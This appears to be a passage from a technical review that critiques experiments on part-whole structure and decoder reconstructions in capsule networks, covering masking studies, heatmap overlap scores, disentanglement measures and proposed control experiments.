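The threshold of 0.4 is strict for a network with ten classes, where every coupling starts at 0.1. If $b_{ij}$ stays at zero for nine of the classes, it has to reach about 1.8 for the tenth before that coupling exceeds 0.4. Sabour and colleagues found that the $b_{ij}$ values changed by only 0.007 on average in the second round, so only exceptional capsules would qualify in a network like theirs. On CelebA the threshold has no effect, because the larger of two couplings that add up to 1 is always at least 0.5.

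Some experiments mask only the primary capsules, and others mask both layers, which AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas call the complete path. Results from the complete path are harder to interpret because every primary capsule takes input from all 256 filter maps. When 221 of the maps are set to zero, the ten remaining capsules no longer produce their usual outputs, so a poor picture could result from the damaged inputs even if the right ten capsules were kept.

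### Ten capsules or ten capsule types

The meaning of $k = 10$ depends on whether a unit is a capsule type or an individual capsule. The 2017 network has 32 types of primary capsule and, on MNIST, 1,152 individual capsules, so ten units would be almost a third of the layer if counted as types but less than 1% if counted as individual capsules.

AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas refer to 32 primary capsules, which suggests that they are counting capsule types. Other parts of the study make sense only if the units are individual capsules. One experiment uses the 200 highest-ranked units of the primary layer, which is impossible if there are only 32. The selection algorithms also rank coupling coefficients. Each individual capsule has its own coefficients, and no step averages them over the capsules of a type.

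The small overlap between classes also indicates that a unit is most likely an individual capsule rather than a capsule type. If each of ten classes selected ten of 32 types, two classes would share at least 2.4 types on average, because the 100 selections would be spread over only 32 types. For the matrix capsule network on SVHN, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas list seven pairs of classes that share one unit or none, and they report that most units belong to a single class.

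Ten capsules are a small share of the layer, but together they can still receive input from the whole digit. Each capsule's input comes from a patch of 17 × 17 pixels, and four well-placed patches would cover the 20 × 20 box that holds an MNIST digit.

### Accuracy with most units set to zero

The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, first with all its units and then with only those on the backward or forward path.

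| Routing | Units kept | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | all | 99.1 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 84.3 |
| Dynamic | backward path | 78.5 | 87.2 | 80.6 | 99.9 |
| Dynamic | forward path | 95.1 | 88.3 | 86.2 | 99.7 |
| EM | all | 98.0 | 80.0 | 85.7 | 72.2 |
| EM | backward path | 97.6 | 78.7 | 85.1 | 71.2 |
| EM | forward path | 97.8 | 78.9 | 85.2 | 65.0 |

On MNIST with dynamic routing, the complete network misclassified about 90 of the 10,000 test images, compared with about 490 on the forward path and about 2,150 on the backward path. With the complete path, accuracy fell sharply only for the digit 4 on MNIST and the digit 0 on SVHN. Masking the filters alone did little harm on MNIST but lowered accuracy on SVHN, a drop that AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas attribute to differences between the validation and test images.

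The forward path's 95.1% shows that a small fraction of the network can recognise most digits. The backward path's weaker result casts some doubt on the parse-tree claim. If strong couplings to "9" identified the parts of a 9, the ten capsules most strongly coupled to the predicted digit should preserve that prediction at least as well as ten capsules chosen without regard to the digit. With dynamic routing, they did worse on three of the four datasets. The comparison is confounded because only the forward path uses the 0.4 threshold, and AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas don't explain the difference.

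The result on the fourth dataset, CIFAR-10, is stranger. With dynamic routing, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 99.9% on the backward path and 99.7% on the forward path. Setting units to zero cannot add information about a photograph. It could reduce interference from cluttered backgrounds, but to account for the increase it would have to correct almost all of the roughly 1,570 errors in 10,000 test images. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas mention the increase without explaining it.

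One possible cause is that the choice of capsules revealed the true class. If each class has its own list of ten capsules, and the experimenter picks the list by the true label, the list alone can push the network towards the right class. If the experimenter instead picks it by the predicted class, the network should mostly repeat its prediction, including any errors. The published algorithms refer to the predicted class, but they also describe the input as "a sample of a given class", so the lists may have been picked by the true label. The matrix capsule network showed no such gain. Without a replication, the CIFAR-10 figures for dynamic routing are not evidence that few capsules suffice, and they cast some doubt on the other figures from the same procedure.

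### The restricted reconstructions

AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas first masked only the primary capsules and compared reconstructions for different values of $k$. On MNIST and SVHN, the reconstructions were clearly sharper with six capsules than with one and changed little beyond about ten. On SVHN, the forward path gave sharper reconstructions than the backward path.

AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas then masked both layers, keeping 35 filters and ten capsules. The reconstructed MNIST digits were missing parts of their strokes but were still identifiable. On SVHN, the background faded, including the fragments of neighbouring digits. They infer that the selected units mainly represent the foreground digit, and take this as support for looking for parts among those units.

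When both layers were masked, dynamic routing tended to leave disconnected pieces, while EM routing gave blurred digits with connected strokes. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas describe the EM reconstructions as sharper and more detailed than those from dynamic routing when only the primary capsules were masked.

A capsule network that worked as intended would not produce the incomplete strokes, although they are the most suggestive result because they look like a digit with some of its parts removed. In the invented example of the 9, the loop voted (2, 0) and the stem voted (2, 1), and after the second round the output of the "9" capsule was about (0.91, 0.10). Suppose the experimenter masks the stem and the stray mark, and the loop keeps its coupling of 0.83. The total input to the "9" capsule is then (1.66, 0), and its output is (0.73, 0). This output is shorter than the original but points in nearly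 the same direction, so the decoder should draw much the same 9, including the stem.

A part votes for the pose of the whole digit, so when the parts agree, any one of them specifies the whole. Masking the stem's capsule should therefore leave the stem in the reconstruction. If a stroke is missing from an MNIST reconstruction, it may mean only that the class capsule's output has moved away from the values the decoder was trained on. It is not a sign that the network has lost the capsule for that stroke. The gain in sharpness between one capsule and six is equally hard to interpret, because more votes bring the output closer to its usual value whether they come from parts or from detectors of the whole digit.

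The fading backgrounds also have a simpler explanation. According to AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas, reconstructions from the complete networks already kept only the important details of the SVHN images. Some of the fading would therefore occur without any masking.

AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas also judge the restricted reconstructions only by eye. They give no pixel error, so there is no measure of how much worse these reconstructions are than the unrestricted ones or how quickly they improve with $k$. They also don't compare the selected capsules with ten chosen at random, which would show whether the coupling coefficients contributed to the result.

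### Units shared between classes

A unit that represents a part should appear in several wholes, so comparing the capsules selected for different digits is a rough check on whether they represent parts. With dynamic routing on MNIST, 1 and 7 shared four of their ten selected capsules, and 3 and 5 shared three. The pairs 2 and 8, 4 and 8, and 7 and 9 shared two each, and 6 and 8 shared one. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas observe that digits that look similar share more units, as one would expect if the units detect common strokes.

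These numbers are well above chance for individual capsules, since two random selections of ten from 1,152 would share 0.09 capsules on average. The count also excludes some reuse, because the loops of a 6 and a 9 lie at different grid positions and would activate different capsules of the same type.

The other results are less favourable. On SVHN, the digits 0 and 2 shared six units, as did 5 and 9. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas found a weaker relation there between a digit's appearance and its units, and suggest that neighbouring digits in the photographs may be the cause. With EM routing on MNIST, 6 and 9 shared no units, and 5 and 8 shared three. Across all datasets, the shared units were much less active than the units exclusive to one class.

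CelebA is the most informative case because men's and women's faces have the same parts, yet the two classes had no selected units in common. A capsule for a nose or a mouth should be active for both classes, coupling to "male" in one photograph and "female" in another. The ten capsules selected for each class may instead respond to features that distinguish the two groups. Such capsules would help the network classify faces, but they wouldn't represent the parts that all faces share. The selection may also exaggerate the separation, since a capsule whose strong couplings are split between two classes is less likely to reach the top ten for either.

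### Changing the class capsule over its full range

AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas also revisited the 2017 experiment in which the decoder redraws a digit after one number in its class capsule is changed. They considered the original range of ±0.25 arbitrary, so they ran the examples of each class through the network and recorded the smallest and largest values in the class capsule's output.

With dynamic routing on MNIST, the values ranged from −0.55 to 0.5 for the digit 5 but only from −0.1 to 0.47 for the digit 6. The range across all ten digits was −0.55 to 0.5 on MNIST and −0.6 to 0.6 on SVHN. In the matrix capsule network, nearly every class had a range of about 0.1 to 1.

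They divided the overall range into twelve steps and replaced one number at a time with each value, leaving the other fifteen unchanged. The decoder produced an image from each result, which they fed back into the capsule network to see whether it still recognised the digit.

In several digits, a single number changed both the slant and the thickness of the strokes, and the same number could control different features in different classes. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas conclude that the representation is not disentangled, meaning its numbers don't each control one visual property. The wider range mattered most for two newer and deeper capsule networks. Changes within ±0.25 had barely visible effects in these networks, but changes across the measured range rotated the 1 and the 6 and deformed the 9. In the recognition check, accuracy stayed fairly high for the 2017 design but fell gradually for the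 matrix capsule network as the replacement values approached the top of the range.

The overall range includes values that some capsules never produced. The "5" capsule can output −0.55, for example, but the "6" capsule never produced anything below −0.1, so some drawings come from outputs that no real 6 would cause. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas therefore repeated the experiment for the digits 2, 8 and 9 with each digit's own range. In some cases, changing a single number still altered both slant and thickness, and in others it altered both brightness and shape.

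These results weaken the impression from the 2017 pictures that individual numbers have clear meanings, and they agree with what Punjabi and colleagues found without a decoder. They are less relevant to whether the network learned parts, because a class capsule could mix slant and thickness in one number while the primary capsules below it still represent loops and stems well.

### Overlap between part and whole heatmaps

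AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas measured part-whole relations more directly by comparing the pixels that matter to a primary capsule with those that matter to a class capsule. If the primary capsule represents a part of the object that the class capsule represents, its pixels should lie within the class capsule's pixels.

They passed only one primary capsule's output forward and recorded the class that the network predicted from it. They then calculated how strongly this prediction would respond to a small change in each pixel of the input. The result is a heatmap $h$ for the capsule, with a value $h_p$ at each pixel $p$. They made a second heatmap for the class capsule and turned it into a mask $M$ by keeping only the pixels above a threshold. The overlap measure, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of the part's heatmap that falls inside the mask:

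$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} h_p}{\sum_p h_p}$$

A score of 100% means that the part's heatmap lies entirely within the whole's. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas calculated scores for the 200 highest-ranked primary capsules, first one capsule at a time and then with all 200 combined. The combined heatmap takes the largest value at each pixel. These are the mean scores for dynamic routing, in percent, at three thresholds:

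| Dataset | Single, 0.1 | Single, 0.25 | Single, 0.5 | Combined, 0.1 | Combined, 0.25 | Combined, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12 | 3 | 31 | 12 | 3 |
| SVHN | 60 | 26 | 6 | 55 | 25 | 7 |
| CelebA | 44 | 18 | 4 | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73 | 33 | 5 | 62 | 24 | 4 |

EM routing gave similar or lower scores in most cases, for example 22%, 8% and 2% for single capsules on MNIST. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas had expected more overlap. They write that the scores suggest capsule networks may not encode part-whole relationships effectively.

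They also caution that the low scores may come from the measurement rather than the networks. The heatmaps consist of scattered points, and overlap measures of this kind favour smooth, continuous heatmaps. Two sparse heatmaps can belong to the same stroke and still have few pixels in common. To test this, they propose a comparison with Grad-CAM, which produces smoother heatmaps. They also limited the analysis to 200 capsules because of the computation required.

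The threshold explains much of the decline across each row of the table. A higher threshold removes pixels from the mask, so the share of the part's heatmap inside it cannot rise. A score of 3% would be poor if the mask covered a third of the image, but if the mask covered only 3%, an evenly spread heatmap would score the same. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas don't report the size of the masks, which makes the scores hard to judge in absolute terms.

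On CelebA and CIFAR-10, the combined scores fell even though the heatmaps of different capsules complemented one another and together covered much of the object, as the parts of a whole should. The scores fell because the combined heatmap extended beyond the sparse mask of the class capsule. Relevance mass accuracy falls when a part lies outside the whole, but it does not rise when several parts cover the whole between them. On MNIST and SVHN, adding capsules hardly increased the coverage, and AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas suspect that the capsules for these datasets are largely redundant.

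A high score wouldn't have established part-whole structure either, because a primary capsule that responds to complete 9s would have a heatmap much like that of the "9" capsule and could score close to 100%. The procedure may also compare pixels that support different classes, since the network may predict one class from a single capsule and another from all its capsules. The single capsule's heatmap might then show the pixels that support a 3, while the mask shows those that support a 9. The low scores are therefore only weak evidence against part-whole structure.

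### Masked paths in a matrix capsule network

In their matrix capsule study, Bondarenko and colleagues, from the same group at the University of Antwerp, used masking to search for something like a parse tree. They used their decoder only to redraw digits after changing the pose matrix. They report only classification accuracy for the masked network, so the study does not test whether a few capsules are enough to reconstruct a digit.

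The network had the same sequence of layers as the original matrix capsule network and used two rounds of routing. Bondarenko and colleagues say they, like others before them, had difficulty matching the original's performance, so their network may not represent the design at its best.

Bondarenko and colleagues first examined the activations, which in a matrix capsule represent the probability that an entity is present. For each digit, they plotted the minimum, maximum and mean activation of every capsule type. As expected, the class capsule for the correct digit had the highest mean activation. In the primary layer, all plotted activations were between about 0.48 and 0.52, and in the layers above, the mean activations looked much the same for all ten digits. They conclude that activations alone are a poor guide to the network's predictions.

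This is also a problem for the parse tree, because its nodes are the active capsules. A capsule type that detects loops should be far more active for an 8 than for a 1, and an activation near 0.5 for every digit doesn't show whether a loop is present. The pose matrices could still carry the missing information, but then the network isn't using activations as they were designed to be used.

Bondarenko and colleagues next ranked the capsules by their routing coefficients, this network's equivalent of coupling coefficients. They averaged each coefficient over the training images and calculated how much a capsule's averages varied across its possible parents. They reasoned that a capsule contributes little to the result if it divides its vote evenly among those parents, and more if it divides its vote very unevenly.

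Because the ranking uses averages over images, it favours capsules with fixed connections over the capsules that matter most for a parse tree, whose connections change with the image. A capsule that always sends its vote to the same one of ten parents has an average of 1 for that parent and 0 for the other nine, which gives a variance of 0.09. A loop capsule that sends its vote to "8" in half the images and to "9" in the other half has a variance of 0.04, although it does what image-specific assignment requires.

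Bondarenko and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked capsules and measured accuracy as they increased the number kept. In the last two layers before the class capsules, keeping the top half brought accuracy close to the full network's. In the primary layer, accuracy rose more gradually. They think this fits the idea that primary capsules encode simple features common to many concepts, but any layer that spreads its information over many units would show the same gradual rise.

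They then fixed one mask for each layer and applied the masks in all combinations:

| Capsule layer | Capsules in the layer | Capsules kept | Share masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 6,272 | 5,398 | 14% |
| First layer above | 1,152 | 668 | 42% |
| Second layer above | 512 | 217 | 58% |

Each mask alone lowered accuracy from 97% to no less than 96%. Masking the two upper layers together lowered it to 92%, and masking all three, which set about a fifth of the network's capsules to zero, lowered it to 91%. The combined losses are larger than one would expect from the separate results, probably because the capsules kept in one layer depend on capsules that another mask removes. A set of capsules that is sufficient when the rest of the network is intact may therefore not be sufficient when other layers are also masked.

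AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas selected ten primary capsules, whereas Bondarenko and colleagues kept more than 5,000 and still lost accuracy when they masked the layers above. The two studies used different architectures and rankings, and their masks also differed in scope. Bondarenko and colleagues applied one mask to every image, so the remaining capsules had to serve all ten digits. AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas selected units for a particular image or class, which can require far fewer capsules because only one answer has to be preserved. They did not suggest that ten capsules would be enough for all digits, so their $k = 10$ is not an estimate of how many parts the network has learned.

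## How much of the reconstruction comes from the decoder

The argument from a restricted reconstruction to part-whole structure has three premises:

1. If the picture is good, the capsules that the experimenter kept carry its content.
2. If a small set of capsules is enough for a good picture, the set consists of parts.
3. The network joins these parts into wholes.

The first premise is not obvious, because the reconstruction depends on both the capsule outputs, which change from image to image, and the decoder's weights, which are the same for every image. The 2017 decoder has about 1.4 million weights, and after training on 60,000 digits they can store a great deal about what digits look like.

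### The class template

Because the mask leaves only one digit's block of sixteen numbers, the decoder can draw a typical example of that digit from the block's position alone. The 512 units in its first layer receive

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{A}_k \mathbf{v}_k + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_k$ is the output of the remaining class capsule, $\mathbf{A}_k$ contains the 512 × 16 = 8,192 weights from that capsule, and $\mathbf{b}$ contains the biases.

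Suppose the sixteen numbers contained no information beyond the class. The decoder would then minimise its squared error by drawing the average of all training images of that class, which for a 9 is a blurred figure with a loop and a stem. If the numbers also describe the particular 9, the ideal decoder draws the average of all images that would produce those numbers. Close to the average output of the class, $\bar{\mathbf{v}}_k$, the drawing is approximately

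$$D_k(\mathbf{v}) \approx D_k(\bar{\mathbf{v}}_k) + \mathbf{J}_k(\mathbf{v}-\bar{\mathbf{v}}_k)$$

Here $D_k(\bar{\mathbf{v}}_k)$ is a template, a typical 9. Each of the sixteen columns of $\mathbf{J}_k$ is a pattern of pixel changes that might thicken the strokes or increase the slant. The template and the patterns come from the decoder's weights, and the capsule determines only how much of each pattern to add.

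A loop in the reconstruction of a 9 is therefore almost no evidence that the capsules describe a loop, because the decoder's template for a 9 already has one. Details that vary between 9s, such as a loop left open at the top or a stem that curls, are better evidence. The reconstructions in the 2017 paper preserve such details and put overlapping digits in the right places, so the class capsules must encode much more than the digit's class.

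To separate the capsules' contribution from the decoder's, an experimenter could replace the sixteen numbers with their class average, decode the result, and measure how much worse the picture becomes. Without such a control, it is easy to credit the capsules with the whole reconstruction. The control matters most for the experiments that kept ten primary capsules, because their main observation was that the digits remained identifiable, and the decoder will produce an identifiable digit from any class capsule output that roughly resembles the ones it had in training.

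Work on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, shows how strongly the decoder favours typical digits. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, found that the decoder reconstructs these images with much larger errors than ordinary ones when it uses the capsule of the predicted class. They explain that an adversarial image does not look like a typical member of that class. A large error can therefore help detect adversarial images.

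Qin and colleagues also tested the alarm on digits with fog, noise, inverted brightness and other corruptions. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary validation images had a smaller error. The capsule network misclassified 84% of the foggy digits and 91% of the inverted ones, and almost none of these misclassified images had an error below the threshold. We would expect this from a decoder that can draw only clean digits on a black background. A clean reconstruction of a corrupted image is therefore weak evidence that the capsules have filtered out the corruption, since the decoder may be unable to draw it.

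### The same decoder on convolutional networks

Frosst and colleagues report that their method works "quite well" for ordinary convolutional networks trained to reconstruct the image from all or part of the last hidden layer. This suggests that good reconstructions don't depend on what is special about capsules.

Qin and colleagues tested this more systematically with two convolutional networks. In the first, they divided the last hidden layer into one group of units per class and used the sum of each group as the score for its class. The decoder received only the group of the predicted class, as if the group were a class capsule. In the second, the decoder received the whole layer without a mask. Both networks had the same number of parameters and the same decoder design as the capsule network.

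The table gives their results on MNIST. An attack counts as undetected if it changes the network's prediction and keeps the reconstruction error below the threshold. The Carlini-Wagner attack is designed only to change the prediction, while the reconstructive attack is also designed to lower the reconstruction error. Both attacks in the table are designed to produce a particular wrong class.

| Network | Errors on ordinary digits | Undetected, Carlini-Wagner | Successful, reconstructive | Undetected, reconstructive |
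|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 0.6% | 2% | 50.7% | 33.7% |
| Convolutional, masked | 0.7% | 8% | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| Convolutional, unmasked | 0.6% | 47% | 95.5% | 71.2% |

Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, most of the improvement comes from the mask, which lowers the undetected share from 47% to 8% without any capsules, and the capsule network lowers it further. Against the reconstructive attack, most of the capsule network's advantage comes from its classifier, because the attack changed its prediction only about half as often as the masked convolutional network's. Of the attacks that succeeded, about 66% went undetected in the capsule network and 69% in the masked convolutional network. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, however, these shares were 43% and 88%, so the capsule network has some advantage that the mask cannot explain.

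Qin and colleagues interpret this advantage as a sign that capsule networks use features closer to those people use. Many successful attacks on the capsule network made the image look like the target class, which rarely happened with the convolutional networks. This is some evidence for the first premise, because it suggests that the capsule outputs and the picture are hard to change without changing what the image shows. But the evidence concerns the appearance of whole digits, and we can learn little from it about their parts.

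They also compared three ways of passing capsule outputs to the decoder on CIFAR-10. Detection was best with the mask and worst when the decoder received the outputs of all class capsules. A variant based on DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, did nearly as well as the mask. This variant passes on only the winning capsule's vector, so the decoder can't identify the class from the position of a block in its input. It can still produce a class template if the vector itself encodes the class.

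### Changing coordinates inside a capsule

Reconstruction quality also cannot reveal what the individual numbers in a capsule mean. Take any invertible 16 × 16 matrix $\mathbf{T}$ and let the capsule output $\mathbf{T}\mathbf{v}$ instead of $\mathbf{v}$. The decoder can undo the change if its first layer uses $\mathbf{A}_k\mathbf{T}^{-1}$ instead of $\mathbf{A}_k$:

$$\mathbf{A}_k\mathbf{T}^{-1}(\mathbf{T}\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{A}_k\mathbf{v}$$

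The rest of the decoder receives the same input as before, so it produces an identical picture. A decoder with enough extra layers could also undo a non-linear change.

Suppose one capsule stores a digit's stroke thickness as 0.2 and its slant as 0.1, while a second capsule stores their sum, 0.3, and their difference, 0.1. The decoder can recover the thickness as half of 0.3 + 0.1 and the slant as half of 0.3 − 0.1, so it can draw the same digit from either capsule. But if an experimenter raises the second capsule's first number by 0.1, thickness and slant both increase by 0.05. The second capsule therefore seems to mix two properties that the first seems to separate, although both contain the same information.

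For rotations, the argument extends to the whole 2017 network. Let $\mathbf{Q}_j$ be a rotation in sixteen dimensions and replace every matrix $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$ leading to class capsule $j$ with $\mathbf{Q}_j\mathbf{W}_{ij}$. All votes for that capsule rotate together. Their scalar products with the capsule's output stay the same, so routing produces the same coupling coefficients. The output rotates but keeps its length, so the margin loss doesn't change, and the weights in the decoder's first layer can be changed to undo the rotation. All class predictions and reconstructions therefore stay the same.

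The training losses therefore don't favour storing one property per number. This probably explains the mixtures of slant and thickness that AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas found. It also supports the approach of Punjabi and colleagues, who looked for directions in the capsule's output rather than for single meaningful numbers. If a trained network does store one property per number, something other than the losses must be the cause, such as the optimisation method. Adam, the usual choice, adapts the step size separately for each weight, so it doesn't treat all directions alike.

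Gu and colleagues tested which components make single numbers matter. They gave a convolutional network the same filter sizes and decoder as the capsule network, and a last layer of 160 units. One version had no mask, and a second masked all but the sixteen units of the correct class. A third added the squashing function to the masked version, which made it equivalent to the capsule network with routing turned off.

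They transformed test images step by step, for example by rotating them, and recorded how much each number in the representation varied. If $p_d$ is the share of the total variance in dimension $d$ of a sixteen-number capsule, their compactness score is

$$C = \sum_{d=1}^{16} p_d \log(16\,p_d)$$

The score is 0 if all sixteen numbers vary equally and $\log 16 \approx 2.77$ if only one of them varies.

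| Network | Rotation | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Scale | Horizontal shear | Vertical shear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, unmasked | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| Convolutional, masked | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.0032 | 0.0052 | 0.0058 | 0.0022 |
| Masked, with squashing | 0.0325 | 0.2010 | 0.3192 | 0.0146 | 0.0476 | 0.0506 |
| Capsule network | 0.0031 | 0.0107 | 0.0464 | 0.0026 | 0.0098 | 0.0021 |

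The mask raised the score for all six transformations, and squashing raised it further, but adding routing lowered it. The pictures followed a similar pattern. Changing one number had little effect on the picture in the unmasked network, a recognisable effect in the masked one, and a strong effect once squashing was added. However, one number is also a smaller share of the decoder's input in the unmasked network. Gu and colleagues conclude that masking and squashing produce meaningful representations and that routing harms them.

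The ranking is informative, but all the scores are low. If a transformation moved a capsule's output along a straight line in a random direction, the expected score would be about 0.67, twice the highest value in the table. So the scores are no evidence that any of these networks uses a separate number for each property.

### Capsules trained without a mask

How a capsule network is trained affects whether it concentrates the description of an object in one capsule, so reconstructions from one class capsule don't show that it does this naturally. An experiment in *Sparse Unsupervised Capsules Generalize Better* demonstrates this. Rawlinson and colleagues removed the mask and the margin loss from the 2017 network, so that it learned only to reconstruct its input from all its top-layer capsules.

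The capsule layer as a whole produced good reconstructions, but no capsule specialised. Decoding one capsule at a time produced a scatter of small marks with no spatial pattern, and leaving out any one capsule hardly changed the reconstruction. The top-layer capsules also received similar coupling coefficients, which suggests to Rawlinson and colleagues that the routing could no longer build a parse tree.

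A different kind of mask restored specialisation. For each image, it ranks the sixteen top-layer capsules by the routing support they receive and multiplies their outputs by a factor that falls quickly with rank, from 1 for the first capsule to about 0.45 for the second and 0.20 for the third. Another adjustment boosts capsules that rarely rank first. Training uses no class labels.

With this mask, changing one number in the leading capsule again changed the drawing smoothly, for example by adding slant or closing a loop. Some changes turned a 3 into a 5, or a 6 into a 2, so the decoder's templates do not necessarily correspond to classes. They depend on which images share a capsule, and the mask influences that grouping.

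Rawlinson and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the capsule outputs for affNIST, a set of distorted digits. It reached 90% accuracy with the sparse mask and 61% without any mask, although both networks had learned to reconstruct from MNIST alone. They take this as a sign that the specialised capsules generalise better. But when the classifier was trained only on MNIST outputs, its accuracy on affNIST was 17% with the sparse mask and 16% without. The experiment also removed both the original mask and the margin loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. Gu and colleagues removed the mask but kept the margin loss, and their simplified capsule network still did well on affNIST.

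### Transformed capsules and different decoders

One way to find out what the decoder contributes is to change the capsules in a way that should have a known effect on the reconstruction. Zhao and Cheng (2021), in *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing*, trained a network whose last layer is a grid of capsules corresponding to positions in the image. They rotated, flipped, shifted or rescaled this grid and then ran the decoder. If the grid preserves the layout of the digit, the reconstructed digit should be transformed in the same way.

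They compared this network with an ordinary convolutional network and with the 2017 capsule network. The 2017 network's class capsules have no grid, so in that network they transformed the primary capsule layer instead. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel between the drawing and the correctly transformed digit.

| Transformation | 2017 capsule network | Convolutional network | Cluster routing |
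|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0176 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.1186 | 0.0234 | 0.0078 |
| Rotation by 180° | 0.1012 | 0.0431 | 0.0092 |
| Shift by two positions | 0.0742 | 0.1297 | 0.1279 |
| Enlargement to twice the size | 0.2714 | 0.0264 | 0.0275 |

An all-black image would have an error of about 0.11 for a typical MNIST digit, so the 2017 network's drawings were about as far from the rotated digits as a blank image. Zhao and Cheng write that this network "seems to be always trying to reconstruct the original image", and they observed this for every test image. This fits the template explanation. Even when the primary capsules are in the wrong places, the decoder draws an upright digit because it has only learned to draw upright digits.

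The decoder may not be solely responsible for the differences between the networks. The 2017 decoder is fully connected and has separate weights for every pixel, whereas the other two networks had convolutional decoders, which apply the same weights at every position. If the input grid of a convolutional decoder rotates, the drawing tends to rotate with it. But the 2017 network also has a separate set of matrices for each primary capsule, so moving the capsules sends their outputs through matrices meant for other positions. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the capsule network from that of the decoder. The results for shifts are also puzzling, because the 2017 network had the lowest errors but Zhao and Cheng judged its shifted drawings to be poor.

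Changing only the decoder gives a cleaner comparison. In *Interpretability Using Reconstruction of Capsule Networks*, Vranay, Ruzmetov and Sinčák (2024) combined one capsule network design with three decoders and trained each combination on CIFAR-10. The fully connected decoder resembled the original decoder. The convolutional decoder enlarged the image in steps, and the residual decoder added shortcuts that let information skip some layers. Structural similarity compares local patterns rather than single pixels, and is 1 for identical images.

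| Decoder | Mean squared error | Structural similarity | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0375 | 0.274 | 71.4% |
| Convolutional | 0.0383 | 0.291 | 71.7% |
| Residual | 0.0330 | 0.404 | 71.7% |

The residual decoder increased structural similarity by almost half compared with the fully connected one, while accuracy hardly changed. Vranay and colleagues conclude that better reconstructions make it clearer what the network has learned. But a better decoder can improve reconstructions even when the network has learned nothing more, and the nearly constant accuracy is consistent with this. The different decoder may also have changed what the capsules encode, because the reconstruction loss trains them too. Training several decoders on one frozen capsule network would rule this out. The study also used a single random seed, so the small differences between decoders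 may not be reliable.

The first premise can fail completely in a more elaborate network from the same study. Direct connections from early layers to the decoder let spatial detail bypass the capsules, so masking the capsules cannot remove that part of the picture's content. Vranay and colleagues acknowledge that these connections can make the network harder to interpret. They also added capsules that belong to no class and serve only the reconstruction, for example by encoding the background. With five of these, the reconstruction error fell, but accuracy stayed at 88%.

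### Inversion and probing

Researchers were reconstructing images from networks' internal outputs before capsule networks had decoders. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this without a trained decoder in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015). They started from a random image and adjusted its pixels until the network's response matched its response to the original. Many different images can produce nearly the same response, so they added a preference for natural-looking images, for example by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The researcher writes this preference as a formula, which makes explicit what comes from outside the network.

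In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to reconstruct images from the layers of an image classifier. Like a capsule decoder, this network learned what images look like during training. It recovered colours and rough outlines even from the classifier's class probabilities. A trained decoder can therefore reconstruct a picture from a layer that was not designed to describe an image's layout.

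In their decoder-free experiments, Punjabi and colleagues followed the earlier approach of searching for images that activate a class capsule as strongly as possible. They smoothed the candidate image every hundred steps and kept its pixels between 0 and 1. All 100 images for the "6" capsule showed a loop and an upward tail, while those for an ordinary convolutional network showed little more than a vague oblong in the lower half. Noise largely obscured the digits in images from a capsule network trained without the decoder loss.

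These images support the first premise, because a class capsule seems to hold the shape of its digit even when no decoder produces the image. They also confirm that the decoder loss changes what the capsules encode. The convolutional network had no decoder loss, so its poor images may reflect the missing loss as much as the missing capsules. Punjabi and colleagues suggest a comparison with a convolutional network trained to reconstruct.

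Language researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal outputs. High accuracy could mean that the outputs represent the property, or that the probe has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a control task that gives every word type a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. It defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

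A similar control for a capsule decoder would freeze the capsule network and train a new decoder on targets shuffled within each class, so that the capsule output for one 9 is paired with the image of another. The decoder could then learn only the class from the sixteen numbers, and the best it could do for a new image of a 9 would be to draw the average 9. The normal decoder's improvement over this one would measure what the capsules contribute beyond the template. A different control would train a decoder with unshuffled targets on a capsule network with random weights, to show how much of the picture survives without any learning in the capsules.

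### Comparing sets of capsules with one decoder

Defenders of the test have a good argument that comparing reconstructions can be informative even if much of each picture comes from a template in the decoder. If the experimenter uses one fixed decoder to reconstruct the same image from two sets of capsules, the decoder's weights are the same both times, so any difference between the pictures must come from the capsules.

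The reply holds if the decoder draws from the same class block both times. If one set leads to a "9" and the other to a "6", the drawings start from different templates, and the difference between them reflects the classification. Both sets also have to be chosen using the same information. A set chosen using the true label, for example, has an unfair advantage over a random one.

The decoder must also be able to use both outputs. As in the example of the loop and the stem, masking can shorten a class capsule's output without changing its direction much, and the decoder may draw this unfamiliar output badly. Reversing the sign of all sixteen numbers would preserve the information but could still make the drawing bad. So a drawing better than the template is evidence that the capsules contain information about the image, but a poor drawing is not evidence that they lack it. Training the decoder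 in advance on many randomly masked sets would reduce this problem, and the same decoder could then be used for every comparison.

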